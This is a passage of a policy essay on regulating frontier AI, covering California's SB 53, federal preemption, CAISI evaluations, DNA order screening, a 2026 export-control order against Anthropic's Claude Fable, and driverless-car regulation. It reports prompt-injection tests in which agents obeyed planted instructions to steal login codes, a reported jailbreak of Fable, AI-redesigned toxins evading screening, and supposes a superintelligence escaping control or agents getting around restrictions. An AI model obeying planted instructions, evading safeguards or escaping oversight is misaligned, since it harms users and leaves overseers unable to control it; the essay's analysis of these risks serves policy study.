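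But most experts think no known method reliably controls a superintelligence. If they are right, a developer could use every state-of-the-art technique and still build one that nobody can control. The Commission would then have to decide whether to stop a company that had used the best methods available, and neither the act nor the code specifies how much remaining risk would justify stopping it.

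### Whether Washington will override the states

The US government would prefer that states not regulate frontier AI and has opposed their attempts to do so, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Moses lists California's among the task force's targets.

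An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Congress can, and a judge can block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Despite opposition from Washington, California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill that would go further, slowing AI development and imposing "speed limits" (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). CSIS also sees signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. Legislators reached this agreement on procedure while scientists still disagreed about the risk. If Congress overrode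 the state laws without replacing them, Tegmark's remark about sandwiches would again be true of the whole country.

### Technical standards from a federal centre

The U.S. government has an office that studies AI safety, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards and has no power to punish anyone. The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Ball told Tegmark that the new name reflected the center's ultimate goal of producing technical standards.

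CAISI tests models, mostly under voluntary agreements with their developers, and works on methods that others can use. In a 2025 evaluation, it planted malicious instructions, such as one to steal a user's login codes, in material that AI agents would read during a task. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models.

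A law could use a test like this, because two laboratories that follow the same procedure should get similar results. However, the evaluation only compares models. It doesn't establish whether the American models were safe enough, and CAISI has no authority to set a pass mark for them.

CAISI's standards can still gain some legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, and to follow that framework. Once CAISI publishes a standard method for testing whether agents obey planted instructions, a company in California would have to address it, and would break the law if it promised to use the method and didn't. This is close to the process Ball describes, which he expected to take a decade or more. Tegmark objected that superintelligence might arrive first.

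### Screening DNA orders

Ball would rather screen DNA orders than regulate AI models. He told Tegmark that the authorities inspect the restaurant that serves a sandwich, but not the computers it uses to order the ham. Computers and software have contributed to many deaths, he said, but governments don't regulate them in general because they are general-purpose tools. He thinks the same applies to AI models, which are only information and therefore very hard to control.

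DNA manufacturers screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with a database of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. If the sequence is suspicious, they check whether the customer is a legitimate user, such as a vaccine laboratory. Companies with about 80% of the world market do this voluntarily. A 2024 US government framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Ball worked on some of these policies in the White House.

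Screening does not require agreement about AI. It is worth doing whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and whether the risk from superintelligence is 0.01% or 90%. An official can test whether screening works by ordering a fragment of a dangerous virus and seeing whether it arrives.

AI can weaken the screening too. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign dozens of toxic proteins so that the DNA coding for them no longer looked like anything in the databases. Some screening programs missed most of the redesigned versions. The developers patched the programs, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made no toxins.

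The patch worked because the researchers found the flaw before any attacker did and had time to fix it. Screening also has gaps, such as companies that don't take part and machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A government could close both gaps by making screening compulsory, but that wouldn't stop an AI system from doing damage through computers.

### The order against Fable

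At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply in any other way at such short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening. The United States had no general law on AI safety when the department issued the order.

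According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") by asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that no one can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

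The legal basis was export control. An "is informed" letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the method suits a chatbot. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order would also have cut off civilians in countries such as Canada.

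It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to her home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology to her. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department's past rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control, and don't count potential access alone as a release. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers. But the same rules exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

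A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press said this partial retreat did little to answer questions about the "blunt tool" he had used. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. MeriTalk mentions new safeguards against misuse for hacking. Because the controls were lifted, the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

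In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the order as proof that a government can stop an AI model, though he called the process a "clown show". The host, Prakash Narayanan, replied that such unstructured regulation looks selective and almost vengeful. Both are right. The order disproves the idea that governments are too slow or weak to intervene, but there was no published test for Fable to pass or fail, and its release depended on a negotiation between one company and one cabinet secretary.

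SB 53 has the opposite weakness, because it sets public rules for companies but gives California no power to stop a release. Anthropic's statement supports having both, with a government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how permits, recalls, lawsuits and customers can work together when there is good data. California requires a company to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles before testing or operating driverless cars, and a further permit from another agency to carry paying passengers. The department can suspend a permit or restrict it to certain roads. At the federal level, companies certify their own cars but must recall any with a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. That phrase is no more precise than "safely and controllably",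 but regulators have applied it for decades by looking at crashes.

The permit system's harshest test came in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, long before any trial could have taken place, the state suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise recalled the software in its whole fleet and reportedly paid the woman at least $8 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

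Lawsuits have made mistakes expensive elsewhere in the industry. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, which assists a human driver instead of replacing her. Customers also have more influence over the safety of robotaxis than of chatbots, because riders who choose an unsafe robotaxi put themselves at risk. Pedestrians don't get to choose, so they need permits and courts to protect them.

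Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company has an interest in this result, but federal rules have required operators to report crashes since 2021, so outside researchers can check much of it.

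Despite that record, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody crashed or got hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). California could respond to a near miss by barring the cars from one kind of road, while leaving the rest of a useful service running.

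All this depends on failures that happen often enough to count. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that was exactly as dangerous as average would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles:

270 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3.2

Such a fleet would still have about a 4% chance of no deaths at all. Waymo has therefore driven more than enough miles to compare injuries, but barely enough to compare deaths. A type of accident that happens once in ten billion miles would probably not have appeared in the data yet, and an AI catastrophe that could happen only once will never yield a rate to compare.

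People also agree on what a car crash is, and most understand the test "safer than a good human driver." Superintelligence has no equivalent test, because no human does the job it would do and experts don't agree on where a loss of control begins.

Most importantly, society survives car crashes. Even if a crash kills someone, the regulator, the courts and the company are still there afterward, and engineers can correct the software in every other car. Waymo obeyed when California told it to leave the freeways. A superintelligence that had escaped its developer's control would not have Waymo's reasons to obey, and copies of it might be running where no regulator could reach them.

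Smaller AI failures, such as agents breaking into a website or getting around a restriction, are much more like car crashes, because people can count them, learn from them and change the next model. Regulators could use such incidents to restrict a system before anyone gets hurt, as California did with the closed freeway. But they would have to hear about them, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most incidents in which nobody dies or gets hurt.
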